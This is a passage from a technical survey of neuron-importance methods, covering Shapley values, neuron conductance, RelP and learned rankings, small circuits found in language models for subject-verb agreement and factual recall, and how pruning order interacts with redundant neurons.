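
*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) provides separate evidence that harmful units exist, since removing a couple of units raised a network's accuracy on one class. Judging by the PPB figures, a gain for one group may come with a loss for another, so a repair needs to be checked on all groups.

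Ghorbani and Zou's other repair concerned adversarial attacks, which alter an image imperceptibly so that the network mislabels it. The attacker tried to make Inception-v3 give each image a randomly chosen wrong label. The value function was the attack's success rate minus accuracy on unaltered images, so a filter with a high Shapley value was one that the attack exploited. These Shapley values had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with those for ordinary accuracy, which suggests that the attack relied largely on different filters.

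Removing the top 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, about the chance that a random guess among a thousand labels would match the attacker's choice. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%. But the attacker had designed the altered images for the original network, and Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that the modified network remained vulnerable to a new attack designed for it. Removing the filters did offer some protection against attackers without access to the network, since the success rate of attacks designed for other networks fell by 37% on average.

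### Neuron conductance

Ghorbani and Zou compared their values with neuron conductance, a score based on integrated gradients. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define it by splitting the integrated gradients of the input features among the neurons that those features act through. Let F be the network's output, x the input, x′ a baseline such as a black image, and y the neuron's activation. The conductance of the neuron is

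Σ over input features i of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

where the derivatives are those at the intermediate input x′ + α(x − x′). Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed by the chain rule that this equals

∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα

To compute a neuron's conductance, one brightens the image from black to normal in small steps. At each step, one multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The conductance is the sum of these products. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer sum to F(x) − F(x′), the output for the normal image minus the output for the black one.

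Applying integrated gradients to gates, as in the previous section, scales a layer's activations along a straight line from zero. Conductance instead follows the activations the network produces for the darkened images, and these activations may rise and fall along the path.

Like integrated gradients, conductance can detect a neuron whose effect has levelled off, because the path includes the part where the output was still changing.

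Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an earlier Inception network, using 100 ImageNet images and 5,484 filters. For each image, they removed filters in order of conductance until the predicted label changed. This took 3.7 removals on average and 16 at most. They also tested internal influence, which averages the gradient along the same path but ignores how much the activation changes. Removing the top ten filters by that score changed the label for only five of the 100 images.

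When single filters were removed, conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the measured drop in the predicted label's score, compared with 0.92 for activation times gradient. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that removing filters one at a time resembles taking a gradient, so the test favours a gradient score. They therefore added a test that required no ablation. For each set of five image labels, they chose a few filters by each score and trained a classifier on those filters alone. With five filters, the average accuracy over four sets of labels was 68.9% for conductance and 56.9% for activation times gradient. With 20 filters, it was 87.8% and 84.4%. This test measures how much information the chosen filters carry about the label, but not how much the original network uses them.

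A single gradient sometimes predicts the effect of removing neurons about as well as following the whole path. Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of the neurons in a layer of a digit classifier and compared the total predicted effect with the measured one. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the gradient times each neuron's change from the baseline. They warn that the simpler score can fail when effects level off, so the two scores may not perform as similarly in other networks.

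### Shapley values against conductance

Ghorbani and Zou's comparison favoured Shapley values in every test:

| Test | Shapley values | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce ImageNet accuracy to guessing | 30 | about 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels after removing the top 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
| Accuracy on carousels after removing the top 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy on PPB after repair (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
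| Filters removed to stop the original attack | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images after that repair (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

However, the tests measure something close to what Shapley values average. In both the estimation and the tests, Ghorbani and Zou replaced several filters with their means and recorded the same performance measure. Conductance describes how the score for the predicted label builds up as an image brightens, with every filter in place. The results are good evidence that Shapley values predict the effects of removing filters together, but weaker evidence that they are a better description than conductance of how the intact network reaches its decisions.

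The Shapley estimates for overall accuracy also used more data, 25,000 images compared with 100 for the conductance scores. That difference cannot explain the carousel result, where both methods used 25 images. The gap between 8% and 40% there is wide, but the test set was small. If it also held 25 images, those figures represent two and ten carousels recognised.

Ghorbani and Zou report similar computing times for Inception-v3, 21 hours for Shapley values and 19 for conductance. But they computed the conductance of each filter separately, which took about 46 million gradients. With the formula of Shrikumar and colleagues, each backward pass gives the gradients needed for every filter, so 100 images at 50 steps each would need only about 5,000 gradient computations. Conductance therefore seems to have a much larger speed advantage than the reported times suggest.

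### The neurons behind a single prediction

A ranking for a whole dataset may not identify the neurons that produce a particular prediction. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, look for these neurons, which form a pathway from the input to the output. Some earlier methods searched for the smallest pathway that preserves the output when all other neurons are set to zero. One of them, distillation-guided routing, attaches an adjustable gate to every neuron and trains the gates to preserve the output with as many gates as possible close to zero. It can preserve a prediction of the image network VGG-16 at a sparsity of about 87%.

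Khakzar and colleagues argue that a pathway can preserve the output without carrying the input features that led to it. Their argument depends on dead neurons, whose ReLUs output zero for the given image. Removing an active neuron changes the inputs to later neurons and can activate a dead one. In the earlier example where neuron A inhibits neuron B, removing A raises B's output from 0 to 3. A search that checks only the final output might keep B and discard A, even though B's output was 0 in the intact network.

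Khakzar and colleagues designed an algorithm to seek out such pathways. It ranks neurons by first-order Taylor scores, removes the lowest-scoring neuron that is still active, and repeats. They applied it to VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet images until only a tenth of the neurons remained. About 69% of the remaining neurons had originally been dead.

This proves that preserving the output is not a sufficient criterion, but nobody would use such an algorithm in practice. When every gate in distillation-guided routing started at 1, as in the original method, the proportion of dead neurons was only about 8%. When the gates started at random values, the pathways drifted further from the originally active neurons. The original method is therefore much less vulnerable to the objection than the general criterion.

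Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting neurons by their contributions to the output. One of their scores is the absolute value of activation times gradient, a first-order Taylor score. The other approximates the Shapley values of a layer's neurons by applying integrated gradients to them with a baseline of zero. Both scores are zero for a dead neuron, so counting dead neurons could not have produced evidence against either score.

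They also prove that a dead neuron's exact Shapley value is zero, because replacing an output of zero with zero changes nothing. The proof assumes a game within one layer and zero ablation. With mean ablation, removing a dead neuron replaces zero with its average, which may be positive. In a whole-network game, B is active in coalitions that lack A and can get credit there. Ghorbani and Zou used mean ablation in a whole-network game, so a similar objection seems to apply to their values, which can credit a neuron for what it does only in a damaged network.

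However, a dead neuron's inactivity can matter to a decision if the network would have given another answer had the neuron been active. Khakzar and colleagues assume that zero is the right baseline for a missing feature, and whether a dead neuron contributes depends on that assumption.

Two of their other tests do not depend on counting dead neurons. In the first, they restricted VGG-16 to 2% of its neurons and generated an image that maximized the original prediction. For a photograph of figs, the pathways chosen by contribution produced images of figs. Most pathways chosen to preserve the output produced images resembling noise, although routing with gates that started at 1 again did better. These are visual judgements about examples, so they are suggestive at most.

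The other test traced the selected neurons back to pixels. Khakzar and colleagues held all other neurons at their actual values and computed the gradient of the output through the pathway. They deleted varying numbers of the pixels that this gradient marked as most important, retrained the network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Lower accuracy meant that the method had found pixels the network needed.

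On Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.099 for integrated gradients on neurons and 0.117 for the Taylor score. Applying either method directly to pixels gave 0.242. Grad-CAM, an established method that weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, scored 0.096.

These results suggest that the neurons with large contributions carry relevant features, and that the Taylor score finds them almost as well as the approximation to Shapley values. But Khakzar and colleagues did not run this test on the pathways chosen to preserve the output, so the results do not show that those pathways would have done worse.

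### Class selectivity and information scores

A much simpler approach is to look for neurons that respond strongly to one class. Morcos and colleagues measure class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A neuron that averages 4 on zebras and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6.

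The correlation between selectivity and the damage from removing a unit was only 0.095 in a digit classifier. The negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 networks came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which measures how much information a neuron's output carries about the class, even if the neuron doesn't respond mainly to a single class.

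Amjad and colleagues found that part of the problem comes from ranking all layers together. Individual neurons in early layers usually carry little information about the class, but later layers build on their outputs. Removing the least informative neurons in the whole network can therefore remove most of the first layer. Within a single layer, more informative neurons were often more important. In the first layer of a digit classifier, removing the 80 least informative of 100 neurons left accuracy 21.9 points higher than removing 80 at random, while removing the 80 most informative left it 47.4 points lower than random removal.

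The pattern held for many of the ReLU networks but was weak or inconsistent in networks with batch normalization or a different nonlinearity. Information scores also miss neurons that matter only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a class determined by whether exactly one of two neurons is active. Each neuron alone has zero mutual information with the class, but the network may need both.

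Selectivity is more useful for finding which class depends most on a neuron. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of 365 classes would lose the most accuracy after a unit was removed, based on the unit's selectivity for each class. The classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar result for an audio model. Silencing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected its genre classification, while silencing random neurons had no effect.

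None of these ablations shows that a network needed to develop selective neurons. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) objects that single-unit ablation tests only the solution that training happened to reach. Leavitt and Morcos instead added a term to the loss that discouraged selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks largely did not need selectivity, and that reducing it sometimes improved performance. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing selective neurons did more damage early in training than later.

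### How training changes the ranking

Later work supports the finding that a few neurons can be critical, but shows that training affects how concentrated importance is. In the digit classifiers of Dixit and colleagues, removing the top 40 of 200 neurons reduced regularized networks to chance accuracy, but networks trained without regularization were still 50% accurate. The collapse of Inception-v3 after 30 removals therefore may not carry over to other networks of similar size.

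Training also affects whether weight size can stand in for a Shapley value. Dixit and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two in unregularized networks with about 50 neurons, roughly the minimum for the task. The correlation rose in larger networks and was high under L1 regularization, which penalizes the absolute size of weights and drives many towards zero.

The size of an individual weight is also only loosely related to its importance. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, compared the largest 10% of weights with the 10% that reduced accuracy most when removed one at a time. The two sets overlapped by at most about 25%, while unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%. When they removed the largest 10% and retrained, accuracy stayed 10–20% below its original level. Removing a narrow band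 of weights around the largest 0.1% caused this lasting loss, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing the other large weights.

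## Ranking neurons in language models

Researchers usually rank the filters of an image classifier by their effect on accuracy. For language models, they more often rank neurons by their effect on the logit of one possible next word. A logit changes smoothly with a neuron's activation, so it has a useful gradient, whereas the gradient of accuracy is zero almost everywhere because accuracy changes only when the model's answer changes.

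### Which logit to explain

A single logit can be misleading, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a neuron adds 2 to every logit, all the probabilities stay the same, but the neuron still appears to contribute 2 to the chosen word. The difference between two logits, such as those for "is" and "are", avoids this problem. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 3 makes "is" about 20 times as likely as "are".

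The logit difference gives a score of zero to neurons that affect both words equally, such as a neuron that makes the model produce a verb at all. That score is right for explaining why the model chose the singular, but not why it produced a verb. Some questions also have no natural wrong answer to subtract, so Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest logits for these.

### Activation times gradient

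Let m be the chosen logit or difference, and let a be a neuron's activation. By the Taylor approximation described earlier, setting the activation to zero lowers m by about

a × ∂m/∂a

This is the neuron's first-order Taylor score. It has no minus sign because a higher m is better, unlike the loss. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.8, so it adds about 0.8 to the logit difference.

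An experimenter who has a matched sentence with the opposite answer can use the neuron's activation on that sentence, a′, as the baseline instead of zero. The score is then (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a. With a′ = 1.5, the same neuron scores only 0.2, because most of its activation is common to both sentences.

Researchers often score a neuron separately at each token, because it may detect a plural noun at one position and do nothing at the others. Llama-3.1-8B has 459,000 MLP neurons, so a five-token prompt gives about 2.3 million combinations of neuron and position, known as nodes.

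The gradient at a single point can be badly wrong where the model's response levels off, as in the earlier ReLU and softmax examples. Integrated gradients and a newer method called RelP are meant to correct this.

### Integrated gradients on activations

The path for integrated gradients can run through a neuron's own activation. The score is then

(a − a′) × average of ∂m/∂a as the activation moves from a′ to a

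Arora and colleagues averaged over ten points, which takes ten backward passes. This version treats the neuron as an input to the model and leaves the sentence unchanged.

Other versions, such as neuron conductance, gradually change the input from one sentence to the other, which changes the activations. Conductance multiplies each small change in activation by the gradient at that point and adds up the results, while a variant called IG-inputs multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient. Suppose the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, and the activation rises by 4 only in the second half. Conductance is 0 because the gradient is 0 while the activation rises, but IG-inputs gives 2, which is the average gradient of 0.5 times 4. Arora and colleagues note that the two are close when the activation changes at a steady rate.

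### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. Jafari and colleagues published it in 2025, and Arora and colleagues developed it independently. The model runs forward as usual, but the backward pass treats three of its nonlinear parts as constants:

- the number by which a normalization step divides the residual stream;
- the attention weights;
- the curved factor in the SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

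This can help with the SiLU, for example, which computes x × s(x), where s is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 at x = −1.28. Its gradient is zero there, so an ordinary gradient score leaves out any effect that passes through x. RelP holds s(x) at its current value of 0.22, so activation times gradient is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is exactly the change in output from x = 0.

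A drawback of holding the attention weights constant is that a neuron gets a score of zero if it affects the output only by changing which earlier token a later layer attends to.

Llama's MLPs also need a correction called the half rule, because they multiply two functions of the same input. Suppose one function is 3x and the other is 2x, so their product is 6x². At x = 1 the output is 6 but the gradient is 12, so input times gradient counts the output twice. A path through three such MLPs would count it eight times. The half rule divides the gradient by two at each multiplication. Arora and colleagues prove that the scores then add up to the right total in every layer, much as the efficiency axiom requires of Shapley values.

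The half rule also agrees with the Shapley value for a single multiplication. If either factor is zero, the product is zero, so neither factor contributes anything alone and each receives half of the product.

### Two hundred nodes for choosing a verb

Arora and colleagues tested these scores on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They used four tasks in which the model has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject:

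| Sentence | Verb | Changed sentence | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each task, they averaged every node's score over 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring nodes and tested this set, called a circuit, on 40 new pairs. They used mean ablation and two measures. Let m(all) be the average logit difference of the intact model, and m(none) the difference when every node is ablated. Then

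faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(all except circuit) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 with every node ablated. If it is 3.6 with only the circuit active and 0.4 with only the circuit ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 and its completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

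With RelP, about 200 nodes brought both measures close to their ideal values. For a five-token prompt, that is fewer than one node in 10,000. Integrated gradients needed more nodes to do as well.

Measuring MLP activations instead of MLP outputs made circuits about 100 times smaller, an even larger effect than changing the score. The highest-scoring outputs were almost all in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring activations were spread more evenly through the model. Activation scores also varied more widely, so a few nodes accounted for more of the total effect.

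The advantage of MLP activations held in two Gemma-2 models from Google. In Llama, it also held when Arora and colleagues ranked nodes without matched sentences, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients.

Only MLP neurons could be ablated in this test, and every attention head kept working, so the result does not show that 200 neurons can determine the verb by themselves. The logit difference also compares only two words. A circuit could give "are" a higher logit than "is" by the right margin and still give both a low probability.

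### From Dallas to Austin

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues looked at facts instead of grammar. They asked the chat version of the same model for the capital of the state containing a given city, such as Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to connect Dallas with Texas and Texas with its capital.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high RelP scores. Another language model had described each neuron based on the texts that activate it. Arora and colleagues picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling five of the groups changed the model's top prediction in a way that fitted their descriptions, but scaling the "state" group did not change it.

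One neuron in layer 23 had a large effect across the set of 50 questions. Changing its activation alone made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of them. This is strong evidence that a high-ranking neuron can have a consistent role, although this neuron was chosen for its high score.

### Neurons or learned features

Many researchers consider single neurons the wrong unit for explaining a language model, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things and a concept may be spread over many neurons. These researchers train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. They hope each feature stands for a single concept.

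The agreement experiment weakens one argument for using features instead of neurons, that circuits of neurons must be much larger. When Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients, features gave somewhat smaller circuits, but with RelP, neurons did about as well as features learned from the MLP outputs.

Neurons also have practical advantages over sparse autoencoder features, since the model computes with neurons directly. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the model's activations only approximately, and the part it misses has no interpretation. It may also split one concept into several features, and someone has to train a new autoencoder for each model.

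A small circuit can still be hard to understand. One of the highest-scoring neurons for "The secretaries near the cars" responds negatively to plural subjects in English and positively to Spanish and Portuguese forms of the verb "to be able to". The automatic description of another mentions production processes, which have no obvious connection with grammar. In the Dallas circuit, fewer than one in ten neurons belong to the six groups.

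The case for learned features is therefore stronger for describing what each part represents than for finding a small set that controls the output. Subject-verb agreement may also be a test that favours neurons, because it comes up in almost every sentence and training probably dedicates neurons to it. Rarer concepts may be spread across more neurons.

### Learning the ranking

Instead of calculating scores from a formula, one can train them. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give each neuron an adjustable score that starts at zero. Each training step has four parts:

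1. Draw a random budget k, the number of neurons to keep.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher scores getting larger weights.
3. Run the model with each neuron's output mixed with its output on the matched sentence. A neuron with a weight of 0.7 keeps 70% of its own value.
4. Adjust the scores to increase the logit difference.

To compute the weights, the method adds the same constant to every score and applies the S-shaped function s to each result. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, while a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, so the set for a smaller budget fits inside the set for a larger one. The method is named after Russian dolls for this reason.

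The method is closely related to integrated gradients. All scores start equal, so the first step moves every neuron the same distance between the two sentences. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that the first update gives, on average, the integrated-gradients scores with some points on the path weighted more than others and the mean subtracted. Later steps test each neuron in networks that already favour the high-scoring ones, so the ranking can reflect how neurons work together.

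They compared the method with gradient scores in Llama-3.1-8B, using the same four kinds of agreement sentence. They replaced the activations of neurons outside each set with their values on the matched sentence. The table gives averages over the four tasks. Every method except the random order used the same number of backward passes.

| Ranking of MLP neurons | Area under the faithfulness curve | Compactness |
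|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Activation times gradient | 1.77 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.81 | 0.68 |
| Matryoshka | 6.50 | 0.63 |
| Matryoshka, favouring small budgets | 4.66 | 0.69 |

The first measure averages faithfulness over circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the nodes. The learned ranking scores far higher than the others on this measure, but the size of its lead is misleading. Its value of 6.5 means that its circuits typically have a much larger logit difference than the whole model. This can happen when a ranking puts neurons that reduce the logit difference last, so most circuits leave them out. The target for reproducing the model's behaviour is a faithfulness of 1, which the learned circuits typically far exceed.

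Compactness is a more useful measure when the goal is to find a small set of neurons. It is the share of test pairs on which the circuit still prefers the right verb, averaged over circuit sizes with more weight on small circuits. On this measure, the standard Matryoshka ranking did slightly worse than integrated gradients, and the version that favours small budgets did slightly better. Training the ranking therefore did little to help find the few neurons that preserve the right answer. The same was true on four arithmetic tasks.

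The random order is a useful baseline for all of these methods, but it is easy to beat because most neurons have little to do with verbs. Its compactness of 0.02 means that a random set of neurons preserves the right verb only when it includes nearly all of them. Even activation times gradient, the simplest score in the table, does about 30 times better.

The compactness results also support the comparison between neurons and learned features. With integrated gradients, neurons scored 0.68 on the agreement tasks and sparse autoencoder features scored about 0.65.

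RelP's advantage may be limited to small units. When Arora, Acharya and colleagues ranked whole attention heads and MLP blocks on 12 combinations of model and task, RelP had an average area of 0.72. Integrated gradients with ten steps reached 1.30, and the Matryoshka ranking reached 2.06.

### Eighteen grammar neurons

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied agreement in more detail in pythia-1b, an open model with about 131,000 MLP neurons. They used pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", 400 to rank neurons and 192 to test them.

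RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, whereas unrelated rankings of so many neurons would usually share none. Further down, the ranking depends more on technical choices. Yao and colleagues compared two versions of RelP that differ in whether they count a neuron's effects through later MLP neurons. The two versions shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024.

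Neither counting nor excluding a neuron's indirect effects is clearly right. If neuron A affects the verb by activating neuron B, counting indirect effects credits both neurons with the same contribution, while excluding them makes A look less important than it is.

Two gradient methods can agree because they share the same errors, so Yao and colleagues tested the neurons by intervening on them. They started with 21 candidates, most of them from the RelP ranking and a few from another method. They dropped three neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal made the least difference. This left 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, and eight act at the last word before the verb. The head carries information from the subject to that last word.

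They measured the circuit's necessity by mean ablation. In the intact model, the right verb was about 32 times as likely as the wrong one, a logit difference of 3.48. Ablating the circuit reduced the difference to 0.76, a drop of 78%. To measure sufficiency, they replaced the circuit's activations with those from the matched sentence, which has the opposite grammatical number. The difference fell to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to −3.48, the value for a complete switch.

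These figures are high for so few components. The same intervention on the head and every MLP neuron in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, gave only 83% and 88%.

However, much of the effect comes from the attention head. The head alone had a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%, and adding the 18 neurons raised these by 11 and 15 percentage points. These increases probably understate the neurons' importance, because the ten at the subject act largely through the head, so ablating the head already blocks most of their effect.

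Some of the eight neurons near the verb make the right answer less likely. Yao and colleagues kept them because they wanted to describe what the model does, not to maximize its performance. A ranking that includes only neurons with positive scores would miss them.

The circuit also worked on sentences unlike those used to find it. On 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency was 82%. It failed when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb, so it is not a general mechanism for agreement.

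A ranking also describes a model at only one point in its training. Pythia-1b had learned agreement after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, with 99.0% accuracy. At that point, it took an estimated 555 top-ranked neurons at the subject to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. By the end of training, it took about 31, although accuracy had fallen to 94.8%.

The number also varies between models. Yao and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten versions of a smaller model, pythia-410m, that differed only in their random seeds. They left out two versions whose training had gone wrong. The final number ranged from 6 to 58 across the other eight, so how concentrated a skill is depends partly on chance.

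### Shapley values for experts

Estimating Shapley values for all the MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by sampling 100 random orders would take about 46 million evaluations. This would take about two months on one graphics processor at the speed Ding and colleagues reached with a model of similar size.

The values would also be very hard to tell apart. They have to add up to the model's total performance, so if the players are single neurons and the total is 90 percentage points of accuracy, the average value is 0.0002 points. Measuring effects that small would take an enormous number of test questions.

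Researchers therefore usually choose larger players, such as layers, attention heads or experts. An expert is one of several alternative MLPs in the same layer, and a small network called a router selects which experts process each token. The open model Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts in each of its 32 layers. With these 256 experts as players, 100 random orders take 25,600 evaluations, and the average value is about a third of a percentage point.

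Dixit and colleagues computed Shapley values for all 256 experts by disabling them in many combinations. They used three kinds of question: arithmetic, identifying the language of a sentence, and naming the capitals of 20 countries. Experts in the first few layers were important for all three. In later layers, each kind of question depended on mostly different experts. Arithmetic relied heavily on the middle layers, which contributed very little to naming capitals.

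Removing one expert in an early layer lowered average accuracy by 16% from its original 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in the same layer made no significant difference.

Dixit and colleagues then tested the arithmetic ranking on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems that the intact model answered with about 65% accuracy. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-ranked expert reduced it by about as much. Without the top 40, the model solved none of the problems. The ranking was computed without these problems, so the results are good evidence that the values measure something general about the model's arithmetic.

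But an expert contains thousands of neurons, and a high value for the expert does not show which of them matter. An expert may also rank highly mainly because the router selects it often.

Combining the two kinds of score may be more practical, using gradients to find a few candidates and Shapley values to divide the credit among them. For the 18 neurons in pythia-1b, sampling 100 orders with all the other neurons left active would take 1,800 evaluations. Yao and colleagues report that each evaluation takes them one or two seconds, so the calculation would take at most an hour.

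## Redundant neurons and the order of removal

A score measures a neuron's importance in one particular network, and deleting any neuron can change the importance of the others. A ranking that is accurate for the intact network can therefore be a bad guide to which neurons to delete together.

### Duplicates in a removal order

In the earlier example, A and B are duplicates that supply the same 30 points of performance, and C supplies 10 points that no other neuron can. The leave-one-out and first-order Taylor scores for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 10, and the Shapley values are 15, 15 and 10. The table gives the total loss when an engineer deletes the lowest-scoring neurons first.

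| Method | Order | One deleted | Two deleted | Three deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed leave-one-out or Taylor scores | A, B, C | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Fixed Shapley values | C, A, B | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Leave-one-out, recomputed each time | A, C, B | 0 | 10 | 40 |

The fixed leave-one-out order gives the best result for deleting one neuron but the worst for deleting two. The Shapley order loses 10 points on the first deletion, when deleting A would have lost none, but it picks the best pair to delete. Recomputing the leave-one-out scores after each deletion gives the best result for any number of deletions, because B's score rises from 0 to 30 after A is deleted, which leaves C with the lowest score.

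The order A, C, B would also work as a fixed ranking, but no score that gives the duplicates A and B equal values can produce it, because C must then come before both or after both. Recomputing Shapley values doesn't help with the first deletion either, since C has the lowest value in the intact network.

### Do Shapley values overweight duplicates?

*A Cooperation Index for Model Pruning* (2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, argues that the averaging in Shapley values systematically overweights redundant parameters. A's value of 15 includes its contribution when B is missing, but an engineer about to prune the intact network cares only about its contribution when B is present, which is 0.

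The paper proposes measuring how quickly a parameter's marginal contribution decays as other parameters join it. A's contribution falls from 30 to 0 when B joins, while C's stays at 10, so a rule that deletes fast-decaying parameters first would choose A or B. After that, the remaining duplicate's contribution no longer decays, which protects it if the index is recomputed. The paper reports that its index works better than the Shapley value in backward elimination, which starts with the full model and deletes parameters step by step.

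However, fast decay does not always make a neuron safe to delete. If a neuron contributes 100 points alone and 40 alongside all the others, deleting it from the full network still removes 40 points.

Shapley values can also lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose four interchangeable neurons, rather than two, supply the 30 points. Each now has a Shapley value of 7.5, less than C's 10, so deleting neurons in a fixed Shapley order removes all four before C and loses 30 points. Deleting C and three of the four would lose only 10. Dividing the credit overstates the loss from deleting the first duplicate and understates the loss from deleting the last.

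The case for shared credit is much stronger when the goal is explanation. A leave-one-out ranking scores A and B the same as a neuron that does nothing, although together they supply 30 points. Ancona and colleagues argue that a good score should give every contributing unit a nonzero value. They interpret the Shapley value as the expected rise in loss when a unit is pruned along with a random subset of other units. This is a sensible measure of how much a unit can contribute, but it is not the rise in loss from removing that unit alone from the intact network.

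### Why no fixed ranking matches every best subset

In a trained network, too, the better score depends on the task. In the test against the best possible subsets introduced earlier, Adamczewski and colleagues found that exact Shapley values did better than leave-one-out scores at choosing which nodes to remove from the smaller layer, but not at choosing which to keep.

In the larger layer, no ranking could have matched the best subsets at every size. Removing nodes in ranked order produces nested sets, since the first two nodes removed include the first one, but the best sets need not be nested. Adamczewski and colleagues give the example of a layer where the best single node to remove is node 5 and the best pair is nodes 2 and 7. A ranking that puts node 5 first cannot also have nodes 2 and 7 as its first two.

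Neurons that are useful only together can produce this pattern. Suppose that neurons 2 and 7 add 2 points together but nothing separately, while neuron 5 adds 1 point. Deleting neuron 5 loses 1 point and deleting either neuron 2 or neuron 7 loses 2, so neuron 5 is the best single neuron to delete. But deleting both neurons 2 and 7 still loses only 2 points, while deleting neuron 5 with either of them loses 3, so the best pair to delete is neurons 2 and 7.

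In such a case, no ranking can match the best set at every size. The overlap measure divides the number of nodes that two sets share by the number that appear in either, and gives larger sets more weight. The ranking 5, 2 scores 1 for the single node and ⅓ for the pair, a weighted average of 0.56. The ranking 2, 7 scores 0 and 1, a weighted average of 0.67, so it scores higher overall even though it gets the best single node wrong.

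Recomputing cannot solve this problem, because an engineer who has deleted 5 would have to put it back to reach the best pair. To test how much this matters, Molchanov and colleagues in 2019 pruned the 16-filter first layer of a small image network, both by searching every combination and by repeatedly deleting the filter whose removal did the least damage. When they pruned only a few filters, the full search was not significantly better. Choosing eight filters takes 12,870 evaluations by full search and 100 by repeated deletion.

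### Recomputing after each deletion

Molchanov and colleagues also compared fixed and recomputed scores on ResNet-18, without fine-tuning. Fixed scores did clearly worse, whether they were Taylor scores or came from directly measuring the effect of removing each filter. Inaccurate gradients therefore cannot be the only cause, because even an exact leave-one-out ranking goes out of date as soon as the network changes.

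In a larger test, they removed 10,000 filters, about half the total, from ResNet-101, whose error on ImageNet was 22.63% before pruning. Removing all the filters in one step and then fine-tuning gave an error of 25.3%. Removing them 100 at a time, with new scores for each round, gave 24.62%. Recomputing the scores seems to have avoided about a quarter of the added error, but some of the gain may come from the training between rounds, which let the remaining filters adjust. The ResNet-18 comparison is cleaner evidence for recomputing because the weights never changed.

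Deleting neurons in batches brings back some of the original problem. A and B both score zero, so a batch of two would remove both. Molchanov and colleagues therefore advise choosing the batch size based on how correlated the neurons are.

Their method also averages each score over rounds, with a weight of 0.9 on past scores, which reduces noise but delays the response to a deletion. They use squared scores, so B's score would jump from 0 to 900 after A's deletion. Its average would reach only 90 in the next round, below C's 100, so B would be removed next.

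### Dropout and critical filters

Training can make a network more redundant. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, which makes the network less likely to depend on any one of them. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second version of their SqueezeNet gender classifier with dropout, switching off each filter with a probability of one half. Its accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 98.0% for the original.

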